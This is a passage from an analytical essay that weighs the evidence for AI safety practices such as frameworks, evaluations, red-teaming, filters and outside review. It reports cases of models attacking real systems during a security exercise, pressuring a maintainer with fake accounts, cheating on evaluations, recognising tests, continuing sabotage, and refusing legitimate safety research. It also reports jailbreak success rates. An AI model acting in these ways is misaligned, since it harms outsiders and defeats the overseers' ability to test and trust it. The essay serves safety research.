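Combining the companies' best commitments would raise the highest score from 34% to 54%, so their frameworks must differ a good deal. For instance, only Anthropic describes in detail a senior officer responsible for risk. This fits the earlier suggestion that developers copied the decision to publish a framework more than its contents.

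A company could score triple the median by copying its peers' best commitments, but it might not become any safer. The researchers checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. Their criteria also come from other industries, and AHRQ's reviewers found it hard to tell which practices had made aviation safe. The grades are better evidence that the frameworks are vague. For example, many companies write that they "may consider" a pause, which makes it almost impossible for an outsider to show that they broke a promise.

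Reviewers who looked beyond the frameworks did not rate developers much higher. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. It also cites a tracker of the Seoul commitments that gave Anthropic a B− and the other leading developers C or worse.

*International AI Safety Report 2025* describes a study that found companies had kept their earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Companies may have put more effort into labels because the public can easily see them. But they also have good reason to keep security measures secret, and a grader who relies on public information will miss those measures.

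### Whether a framework has changed a decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, including filters and tighter security, because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's policy required these protections for such a model. The company describes the policy as a successful "forcing function", a fixed demand that gets difficult work done on time.

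This is reasonable evidence that the framework changed how the model was released, although it comes from Anthropic itself, and nobody knows what the company would have done without the policy. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also narrowed the standard it was about to have to meet, so that its security no longer had to protect against sophisticated employees who turn against the company. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, but a framework restrains a company less if the company can change it at the last moment.

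Something similar happened with Anthropic's threshold for AI that can do AI research. On 10 February 2026 the company judged that its latest model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its rewritten policy dropped that threshold and kept only a higher one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic explained that the old policy had created a bad incentive, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly precautions or a pause. In this case Anthropic had already decided to publish a report on the model's sabotage risk, whether or not the threshold required it.

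In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software weaknesses by itself. The thresholds in the company's framework cannot have required this, because none covered cyberattacks. The old policy had only named cyber operations as a capability that the company was still assessing, and the February rewrite removed even that. A developer can evidently be cautious without a framework that obliges it to be, which makes it harder to credit frameworks with the caution that developers show.

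### Gaps between policy and practice

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company considered the added risk minimal. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work, and began to track the missing techniques. These gaps between policy and practice are small, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them, since it would have looked better if it had kept quiet.

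According to Duball, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about the security of its models. Months later, during a safety test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Executives had reportedly called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. If the report is accurate, OpenAI put speed ahead of precaution even in its safety testing. The emails cover one episode at one company, so they do not show how common such decisions are.

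*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with people whose job was to bring ethical principles into technology companies' products. They described policies, practices and results that were only loosely connected, and their accounts suggest why. Product launches took priority over their concerns. Managers rewarded measurable progress, which is hard to show in ethics work. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships on which ethics staff relied. Workers who objected to a product often took a personal risk, especially if they came from a marginalised group.

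The study fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling well, but it may overstate the problem, since people who had won their arguments may have had less to complain about. It also covers ethics work across technology companies, and safety staff at a leading AI developer may have more power. Anthropic's framework, for instance, gives a named officer authority to approve or block some decisions about releasing models.

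### Unsuitable methods in AI governance tools

Official lists of AI tools provide more direct evidence that a repository can spread a poor method. In *Risky Analysis*, a 2023 study for the World Privacy Forum, Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon reviewed 18 AI governance tools from around the world. These were guides, checklists and software that governments and international organisations had published or listed to help people make AI systems fair and understandable. More than a third of the tools mentioned, recommended or included a method the researchers considered unsuitable.

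One such method was the four-fifths rule from American employment law. Under this rule, an employer may be discriminating if it selects people from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the group selected at the highest rate. The rule was a rough screen for hiring, and it can mislead elsewhere. Suppose a medical AI system finds 90% of cancers in white patients and 75% in black patients. It passes the test, since 75 is 83% of 90, yet it misses 25% of the cancers in black patients and 10% in white patients.

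The study also criticised uses of LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for explaining why an AI system made a decision. Both run the system on many altered versions of a case to test which changes affect the answer. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues built a system that discriminated by race in real cases but followed a harmless rule for the altered ones, which it could detect because they look slightly unnatural. The explanations therefore made the system appear harmless.

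Both methods have some use for someone who knows their limits. Kaye and Dixon examined what the tools contained, not whether they caused harm, and most of the tools were for ordinary AI systems rather than the most capable models. But their study supports premise 2, because a developer who found the four-fifths rule in a government's toolkit could reasonably assume that somebody had checked whether it suited AI.

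### Similar problems and common rules

Developers may also have similar practices because they face similar problems. Two companies whose models could help a novice make a weapon will probably each test for that ability and filter dangerous requests, even if neither has read the other's framework. The rules also differ where their drafters disagree about what matters. For example, the EU code covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the American state laws leave out.

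Common rules could make it easier to find out what works. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because American facilities had to report their emissions to the government. California, New York, Illinois and the EU code now call for reports of serious AI incidents, which could give researchers an outcome to count. The American laws mostly cover catastrophes, usually those causing at least 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, so they may produce few reports. The EU code also covers serious harm to a single person and serious cybersecurity breaches, so it will probably produce far more data.

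It will still be difficult to compare developers that use a practice with those that do not. The same few companies are subject to all the state rules, even though CSIS describes American states as laboratories trying out different ones. Illinois will usually audit the same large developers that California leaves to decide for themselves. Most of the laws do not cover smaller developers, but these differ from the leading companies in too many ways for a fair comparison. Researchers can compare each company's record before and after the Illinois audits begin in 2028, but models will have changed a great deal by then, so it will be hard to isolate the effect of the audits.

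## Evidence for AI testing and disclosure practices

The frameworks and laws that have spread among AI developers mostly call for testing models and telling outsiders the results. Neither activity prevents harm by itself. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon protects people only if the result is correct and the developer acts on it, such as by adding safeguards or delaying release. A practice can therefore be good at finding faults even though nobody knows whether it reduces harm.

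### Capability evaluations

Developers run capability evaluations so that they can add precautions before a dangerous model reaches the public. Testers choose an ability, such as breaking into computer networks, and write tasks that require it. They try to draw out the model's best performance and compare the result with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework. Most leading developers run some of these tests, and a few run many. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) assessed how well it could do AI research and had scores from 212 benchmarks to draw on.

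Testers usually learn more from a success than from a failure. A model that breaks into a test network can evidently do so, but one that fails may only have lacked time, tools or good instructions. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, showed in 2026 that raising the limit on the computing power a model can use during a test changes how capable it appears. Successes can also mislead, because a model that takes a shortcut to the answer has not necessarily shown the skill that the testers wanted to measure. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

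Tests also become less useful once models solve nearly every task, because strong and much stronger models then get similar scores. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the company's 186-page document, points out that this has happened to Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated AI research. Anthropic kept its rating of that risk at "low", but with noticeably less confidence.

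Finding out whether the results predict misuse is harder. Biological weapons attacks are too rare to provide enough data, so researchers study an earlier step, which is whether a model helps beginners do the relevant work. The Frontier Model Forum advises testers to consider this "marginal risk", meaning what a model adds to what people could already find with a search engine.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest public trial of this question. Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. Together, the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic material. About 5% of the model group completed the core sequence, compared with about 7% of the internet group, or roughly four people against five. The model group did somewhat better on four of the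 five separate tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have more than doubled the novices' chances of success or reduced them.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a very different result for biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Only ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks, and only 47, with a scientific background, did the coding tasks, typically one each. Even so, the confidence interval ran from 2.6 to 6.9, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

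Both studies could be right, because answering a question about a virus is very different from keeping cells alive in a dish. If so, a model's score on a written test overstates how much it would help a beginner in a laboratory. But the laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. The evidence supports using capability evaluations to show what a model can do, but whether they predict misuse is untested.

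### Models that recognise a test

Testers who study a model's behaviour rather than its ability want to know what it does outside tests. But a model that detects a test may behave differently during it.

In July 2026, a security exercise that AISI ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accidentally affected real people and organisations. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in this way in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, it submitted malicious code to someone's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

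AISI's researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises to see how common such attacks were. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, never did. In 2% of runs, Mythos 5 remarked in the reasoning it writes before acting that it might be in a behavioural test. The newer models did this much more often, so the researchers could not tell whether Anthropic had made its models better behaved or only better at spotting tests.

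The distortion could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of tasks when it does not suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test 10% of the time, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 18%. If the next version suspects a test 95% of the time, they will measure 1%, even though its behaviour outside tests has not changed.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked in 32% of runs, but in 89% of them it wrote that its tool results were fabricated, so it might have been more careful on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model describes its surroundings as simulated, because Mythos 5 had described its real targets that way too, often for poor reasons. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that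 the project's maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such files.

The investigation also casts doubt on tests that only ask a model questions. The researchers replayed the incident, adding more and more information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. As they did, Mythos 5 answered more often, when asked directly, that an attack would harm somebody, but it still attacked when they let it continue the task.

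Testers generally acknowledge that models may recognise tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of any of four models sabotaging safety research, but listed test recognition among its limitations. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also raises the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. For now, a clean result in a behavioural test is weak evidence that a model will behave well in use, but a bad result is usually worth investigating.

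### Red-teaming

When a red team finds a way to make a model misbehave, the developer is supposed to repair the fault and have the team attack again. Support for red-teaming is almost universal. A 2023 US executive order on AI mentioned it eight times, and in a survey of staff at leading AI companies, 98% agreed that developers should bring in outside red teams before releasing powerful models. This support shows that the practice is respected, but it doesn't measure what red-teaming achieves.

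Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) whether red-teaming was security theatre. They examined six published exercises, on models including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and found little agreement on the purpose of red-teaming or how to judge its success. Many exercises had a goal as broad as uncovering "harmful" behaviour.

A team's findings depended heavily on who was in it. Crowd workers with limited time sometimes attacked the same weak spot repeatedly because it was easy, which could leave more complicated dangers untested. Teams of specialists chose different risks and explored them in more detail. Developers had no common rules for reporting, and they published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases.

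Feffer and colleagues concluded that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre. They did not dismiss it as useless; they could see only what companies had disclosed, and they accepted that developers may use it effectively in private. Their paper lists questions for organisers to answer before, during and after an exercise, such as which threat they are testing for, what would count as success and who is responsible for fixing the problems found.

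Later work partly agrees. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that AI red teams focus too narrowly on technical weaknesses in the model, when red-teaming began as a way to question a whole plan. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about current efforts but uses examples to make the practitioners' case for red-teaming. In one video-processing product, the team found an outdated component that an attacker could have used to reach internal systems and that a test of the AI model alone would have missed.

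Comparing the faults that separate teams find could help estimate how many they miss. If two teams independently attack the same model and each find 20 faults, with only four in common, a standard estimate of the total is 20 × 20 ÷ 4, or 100. Between them they have found 36, so about 64 remain. If they share 16 faults, the estimated total is 25 and they have found all but one. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find, but both teams will tend to find the easy ones, so the true number remaining is probably higher. Outsiders can seldom make this estimate, because developers rarely publish complete lists of faults from separate teams.

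Different teams sometimes reach the same conclusion. AISI and Anthropic analysed different incidents in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems, and both found that its reasoning was biased towards treating the targets as simulated. But they had shared some of their findings, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

The evidence on whether developers fix what testers find is mixed. In earlier rounds of testing, Anthropic's models often refused to help with legitimate safety research, but by April 2026 AISI saw almost no such refusals from Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The same round tested whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way when they took over a task. Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, compared with 3% for the older Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 never did.

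Successive OpenAI models delivered malicious code more often in the simulated attacks that Järviniemi and colleagues ran. GPT-5.5 never did so, GPT-5.6 Sol did in 7% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. GPT-5.5's result may have been falsely reassuring, because the reasons it wrote for stopping were mostly practical obstacles. A model that holds back only because it cannot carry out an attack already has the fault, and will show it when it becomes more skilful.

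There is good evidence that red-teaming finds faults. Nobody has tested whether it can show how many faults remain, or compared the harm done by red-teamed models with the harm done by similar models that were not red-teamed.

### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score, such as the share of popular misconceptions that a model repeats. Developers use these scores to compare models and to show that their safety work is succeeding. To show that safety work is succeeding, a score has to measure something other than the model's general capability.

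*Safetywashing* (2024) examined how closely safety benchmark scores followed general capability across dozens of models. The researchers estimated each model's capability from standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores on many safety benchmarks followed this estimate closely, and they also rose with the amount of computing power used in training. If the correlation between a safety score and general capability is 0.9, differences in capability account for 81% of the variation in the score. A developer could then rank higher by training a larger model, without doing any safety work. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress in safety.

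A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users, whatever the reason. But a rising score on such a benchmark is poor evidence that a particular safety technique worked, and greater capability can increase other dangers.

Some researchers have tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Richard Ren and colleagues (2025) first established how a model would normally answer a question, then pressured it to answer differently. This let them count lies separately from mistakes. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test that combined the two would have wrongly shown honesty improving.

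Many benchmarks also have basic weaknesses in method. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks, on safety and other subjects, and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers cannot tell whether a two-point lead reflects a real difference or luck.

Publishing a benchmark can spoil it, because the questions may end up in the data that developers use to train the next model. The Frontier Model Forum suggests publishing some of the questions, so that outside experts can judge their quality, and keeping the rest secret. The advice is sensible and clearly reasoned, but the Forum calls its guidance "preliminary thinking" and says it aims to update it.

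Researchers have shown that many safety benchmarks are weak evidence of progress in safety. Benchmarks that separate safety from capability measure safety better, but no one has tested whether models that score higher on them harm fewer people.

### System cards

A system card could reduce harm in several ways. Customers who read about a weakness can avoid relying on the model where that weakness matters, and outside experts can point out a missing test. A developer that knows it must publish its results may also test more carefully. Each of these depends on the card containing the important information and on somebody acting on it.

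Studies have found gaps in AI documentation. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Model cards are the shorter documents on which system cards build. Developers usually described how they had trained the model, but were much less likely to complete the sections on its limitations and evaluation. Most of these models came from small teams rather than leading developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the adoption of model and system cards as uneven, and adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

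The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic ranking, examined what major developers disclose across all their documents. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40. This drop overstates the change in disclosure, because the researchers added criteria and included several companies for the first time. Developers disclosed least about what readers need to know to judge harm, including how people use the models after release and with what effects.

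There is much less evidence about readers. Liang and colleagues added detailed model cards to 42 popular models that lacked them, and the models' weekly downloads tended to rise afterwards. This suggests that some people look at the cards, or at least prefer models that have them, but it does not show that anyone chose a safer model or used one more carefully. A detailed card might even attract users by looking professional, which would make it a safety ritual in the sense used here.

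Experts can learn a good deal from longer documents. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic admitted that one of its filters for dangerous chemistry and biology had a gap that the company failed to notice for eleven months. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi, who was at first sceptical of such reports, credits Anthropic with voluntarily revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming. Few customers will read a 186-page report, though, so these reports probably have most of their effect through a small number of specialists.

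Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn of "paper safety", in which a document only confirms a decision its writers have already made. They discuss safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They think researchers who write safety cases for AI rely too much on testers having found no serious faults in the finished model. Aircraft engineers also run tests, but argue mainly from the decisions they made throughout development to prevent failures. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI researchers want to do more than rubber-stamp a release, and that the tests are a useful part of the argument.

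System cards are best described as untested. They give outsiders information they would not otherwise have, but researchers know little about whether disclosing it makes anyone safer.

### Outside review

Developers benefit from favourable results, so they sometimes let an independent organisation examine their tests and reasoning. Four of them did so for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. "Outside review" can mean very different things, as METR's work on Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows.

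| Subject of the review | What METR could examine | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research (September) | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could review and edit it |
| Misalignment section of the August risk report (October) | The internal version of the report | Could redact or veto it, but redacted nothing |
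| Automated research section of the same report (November) | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their October review as relatively lightweight. The November review was part of a much larger project. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent more than eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

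This review changed what the public knew. In August, Anthropic had written that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

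The measured difference between 1.97 and two is trivial, but the public wording made Anthropic look further from two than it was. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

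METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Readers cannot properly check this estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that the information could help other developers go faster. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its conclusions depended on them, but the public still has to trust METR's judgement about data it would normally be able to examine.

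Earlier reviews had also found problems. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's previous risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to change the public version. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the risk report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests and monitoring.

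Preparing for a review can uncover faults. In summer 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of security tests for cases in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed some relevant records. Staff noticed them in August while gathering material to share with METR, and the records contained a fourth break-in, which happened in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Its own staff did this work, but they might not have found the missing records or widened the search without having to show their records to somebody else.

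These examples support outside review as a way to correct what developers say about their models. They come mainly from one reviewer and one unusually open company, so they may show review at its best. Whether review reduces harm has not been tested, and its timing may limit any such effect. METR published its findings on Anthropic's July models in November, after the company had released a newer one.

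## Evidence for AI safeguards

Developers usually respond to worrying test results by adding safeguards, and several kinds of safeguard have spread faster than the evidence for them. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a supplement to the International AI Safety Report, said that it is often uncertain how well current measures prevent harm. Three months later, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found some mitigations "growing in popularity" but called for more research into how robust they are in practice.

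The supplement cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations that report how they manage AI risks. Few of them systematically tested whether their documented controls matched what happened in practice. Another study found that even leading firms with safety frameworks often had no system for connecting incidents to their safety documents.

### Why safeguards are easier to test than organisational practices

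A researcher can test an AI safeguard by switching it off. To test a filter that blocks questions about weapons, for example, the researcher can send the same 1,000 dangerous questions to two copies of a model that differ only in whether they have the filter. Apart from chance, any difference in the answers comes from the filter. Nobody can test a surgical checklist this way, because a hospital can't be copied. A safety framework is hard to test because the developer that adopts it can't be copied either, and the developer changes many other things in the same year.

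A developer's test of a safeguard is evidence only that the safeguard works under the conditions of that test. It may fail in use, where people phrase requests in ways testers did not foresee and attackers keep trying until something succeeds. Even a safeguard that works in use may not reduce harm, because the people it stops may get the same help elsewhere or may never have been able to carry out their plans.

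Even a test result depends on how hard the testers try. In November 2026 AISI published a case study on monitors, programs that watch AI systems for bad behaviour. It showed that the testers' choice of attacks can make an evaluation of a monitor misleading.

### Refusal training

Developers train almost all leading models to refuse dangerous requests. In the standard method, which is several years old, people rate the model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the highly rated ones. Developers usually add adversarial training, in which they create attacks that make the model misbehave and then train it to resist them.

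A prompt injection attack is an input written to get past a model's safeguards. According to Bengio and colleagues' 2025 supplement, these attacks had been succeeding less often, but a skilled attacker with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. If the tries are independent, a model that resists 93% of single attacks will fail at least once in ten tries about half the time. A developer could then truthfully report from the same test either that the model resists 93% of attacks or that attackers succeed about half the time. The supplement's figures cover models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

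Comparing successive models is a weaker test than switching refusal training off, because newer models are also more capable. But capability does not seem to be the main reason for the improvement. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI concluded that resistance depends mostly on how much effort a developer puts into its defences.

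Refusal training also covers some situations better than others. For instance, researchers have seen chatbots act harmfully more often when working in a language that makes up little of their training data. Training on human ratings can have side effects too, such as teaching a model to flatter its users.

The protection is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, because people can then easily remove the trained refusals from their own copies, which the developer cannot repair. According to the 2025 supplement, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Any refusal training those generators had did not prevent this harm. For models that developers run on their own computers, Bengio and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses.

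### Filters on requests and answers

A filter is a separate program that reads users' requests, the model's answers, or both, and blocks anything that looks dangerous. It can catch requests that the model fails to refuse. If refusal training and a filter each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get through, but if they fail on the same attacks, 10% do.

Anthropic has published detailed results for filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first version, from early 2025, refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and required 23% more computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that evaluates each answer together with the request that led to it. A lightweight check screens every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a check that uses more computing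 power.

Testers attacked the new system for more than 1,700 hours. No attack produced answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is good evidence that the filter makes attacks much harder, though the researchers all work for Anthropic.

The evidence that the new design is better than the old one is less conclusive. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the earlier type of filter, and two in 226,000 attempts against the first filter that read requests and answers together, which is about half as many per attempt. But if the two filters were equally good, the newer one would still have two or fewer of the 15 weaknesses by chance about a quarter of the time. The filters also protected different models, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

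Outside tests support the general finding that stronger defences help. AISI needed ten minutes of expert time to get past one leading system's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for another system released six months later. By then, several companies had added better training, filters and faster repairs, so the increase cannot be attributed to filters alone. A beginner would probably need far longer than an expert.

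AISI eventually got past the safeguards of every system it tested, usually much more easily outside biology. Some systems took hours to break, while others failed against basic, widely available methods. In February 2026, AISI reported an automated method that worked even against the best-defended systems.

Evidence from ordinary use mostly shows how often the filter inconveniences users. Anthropic ran the new system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged about 0.05% of exchanges, compared with 0.38% for the earlier version. The filter would therefore rarely inconvenience anyone, but this does not show how many dangerous requests it would catch, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained. Filters can also fail unnoticed, as with the gap that Anthropic missed for eleven months.

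Bengio and colleagues call filtering "a very effective way to reduce accidental harms and misuse risks". The experiments show that filters block many dangerous answers, but not how much harm this prevents. AISI points out that an answer that breaks a developer's rules may be wrong or too hard for a beginner to use. Someone blocked by one filter may also turn to a less protected model. AISI therefore expects safeguards on the most capable models to delay some misuse and give society time to prepare. The delay may be short, since outside estimates in AISI's 2025 report put open models only four to eight months behind the leading ones.

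### Grok's restrictions on sexualised images

Harm is easier to observe when the model's output is itself the harm, as with a sexualised image of a real person who did not consent to it. In late December 2025, users of the social network X were asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, for many such images. The non-profit AI Forensics examined about 20,000 Grok images from X and found that around half showed people, mostly women, in minimal clothing. The share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026).

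X had restricted Grok's image creation to some paying users on 8 January. The German broadcaster DW reported that the company also announced "technological measures" to stop Grok's account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. These measures could have been refusal training, filters or both. The paywall reduced the number of images and may have changed who was making them, so we cannot tell from the fall how effective the technical measures were.

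AI Forensics found that Grok's own app and website could still produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. The security company Malwarebytes (2026) describes a test in which nine Reuters reporters tried Grok after X had announced the new limits. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of their first 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had told it that the person pictured was vulnerable or would be humiliated.

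The two sets of results are compatible. AI Forensics measured sexualised images as a share of all images on X, which falls if fewer people ask for them. Reuters measured how often Grok complied when somebody did ask. A company could report a large improvement on the first measure while its safeguard still failed most of the time. Fewer such images on X would still be a benefit, even if the paywall caused most of the drop.

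### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by removing certain documents from its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in an unusually well-controlled experiment. They trained several models from scratch with the same structure and the same amount of text, some on the full collection and others on a version without documents related to biological weapons.

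A list of keywords picked out the suspicious documents. The strictest filter removed all of them, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training. A milder filter used a second program in the final stage to decide which ones to keep. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The filtered models knew much less about the biology in question, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text largely failed to restore the missing knowledge. Safeguards added after training withstood less than a tenth as much further training.

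This is strong evidence for small models, but leading models are much larger and better trained. Even the unfiltered model scored only about 50% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would score 25%. If it guessed whenever it did not know the answer, it knew only about a third of the answers. Filtering might leave more knowledge in a model that learns more from the same text. However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites a study of even smaller models in which filtering had a greater effect as model size increased.

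The same paper explains why a comparison model matters. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it on those genomes, which improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities. But without a version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data for comparison, nobody knows how much protection the filtering provided.

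Removing data does not stop a model from using dangerous information it receives later, for instance through a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues found that another safeguard helped with this, but nothing they tested withstood attacks that combined different methods. Removal also seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for simpler behaviour such as offensive language. It can conflict with what customers want, because the coding skills that make a model valuable can also help with cyberattacks.

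There is little evidence from products. OpenAI used some techniques from a group that includes data removal for two open-weight models it released in 2025. It reported that versions it had deliberately retrained for harmful purposes did not reach its "high" danger threshold, but this test of a real product cannot show what data removal contributed. OpenAI also cannot monitor what people do with their own copies, so it would struggle to learn whether the protection works in use.

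### Watermarks and provenance labels

A watermark is a subtle pattern that identifies text, images or sound as AI-generated. In text it can be a slight preference for certain words, and in an image it can be a change to the pixels that is too small to see. A provenance label is metadata that records how a file was made. Companies have kept their voluntary promise to label content better than their other voluntary promises. South Korea's AI law and guidance from a group of south-east Asian countries both include labelling requirements.

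Laboratory results support a modest use of watermarks. One recent method lets people verify an image's origin even after compression and some kinds of editing. But Bengio and colleagues' 2025 supplement also cites studies in which fairly simple changes removed, damaged or forged watermarks. Someone could use a forged watermark to discredit a genuine photograph by making it look AI-generated.

A high labelling rate can hide a complete failure to prevent deception. Suppose a website has 100 AI-generated images, ten of which are meant to deceive people. If the honest creators leave their labels on and the deceivers remove theirs, 90% of the AI images will have labels, but none of the deceptive ones will. Viewers who know about the labels may then trust the deceptive images more, much as employees felt safer after phishing training that did not help them.

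Watermarks are therefore a fairly clear case of adoption ahead of evidence, at least if they are meant to prevent deliberate deception. They can still help researchers study how AI-generated content spreads, and help people who want to know where an image came from. Bengio and colleagues describe these tools mainly as a way to observe how AI is used, which is easier to defend than the claim that they prevent fraud. According to the supplement, companies applied watermarks inconsistently, and it was too early to judge whether most of the new rules would improve safety.

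### Published model specifications

A model specification, or model spec, is a document that describes how a developer wants its models to behave, such as when they should refuse a request. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are examples. Developers can use a spec to guide training, and outsiders can judge a model's behaviour against it.

In *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) found little independent guidance on writing model specs, although developers around the world had begun to publish them. They offer a classification for developers to draw on, advice on writing and using a spec, and recommendations for companies and governments. They also list eight open problems.

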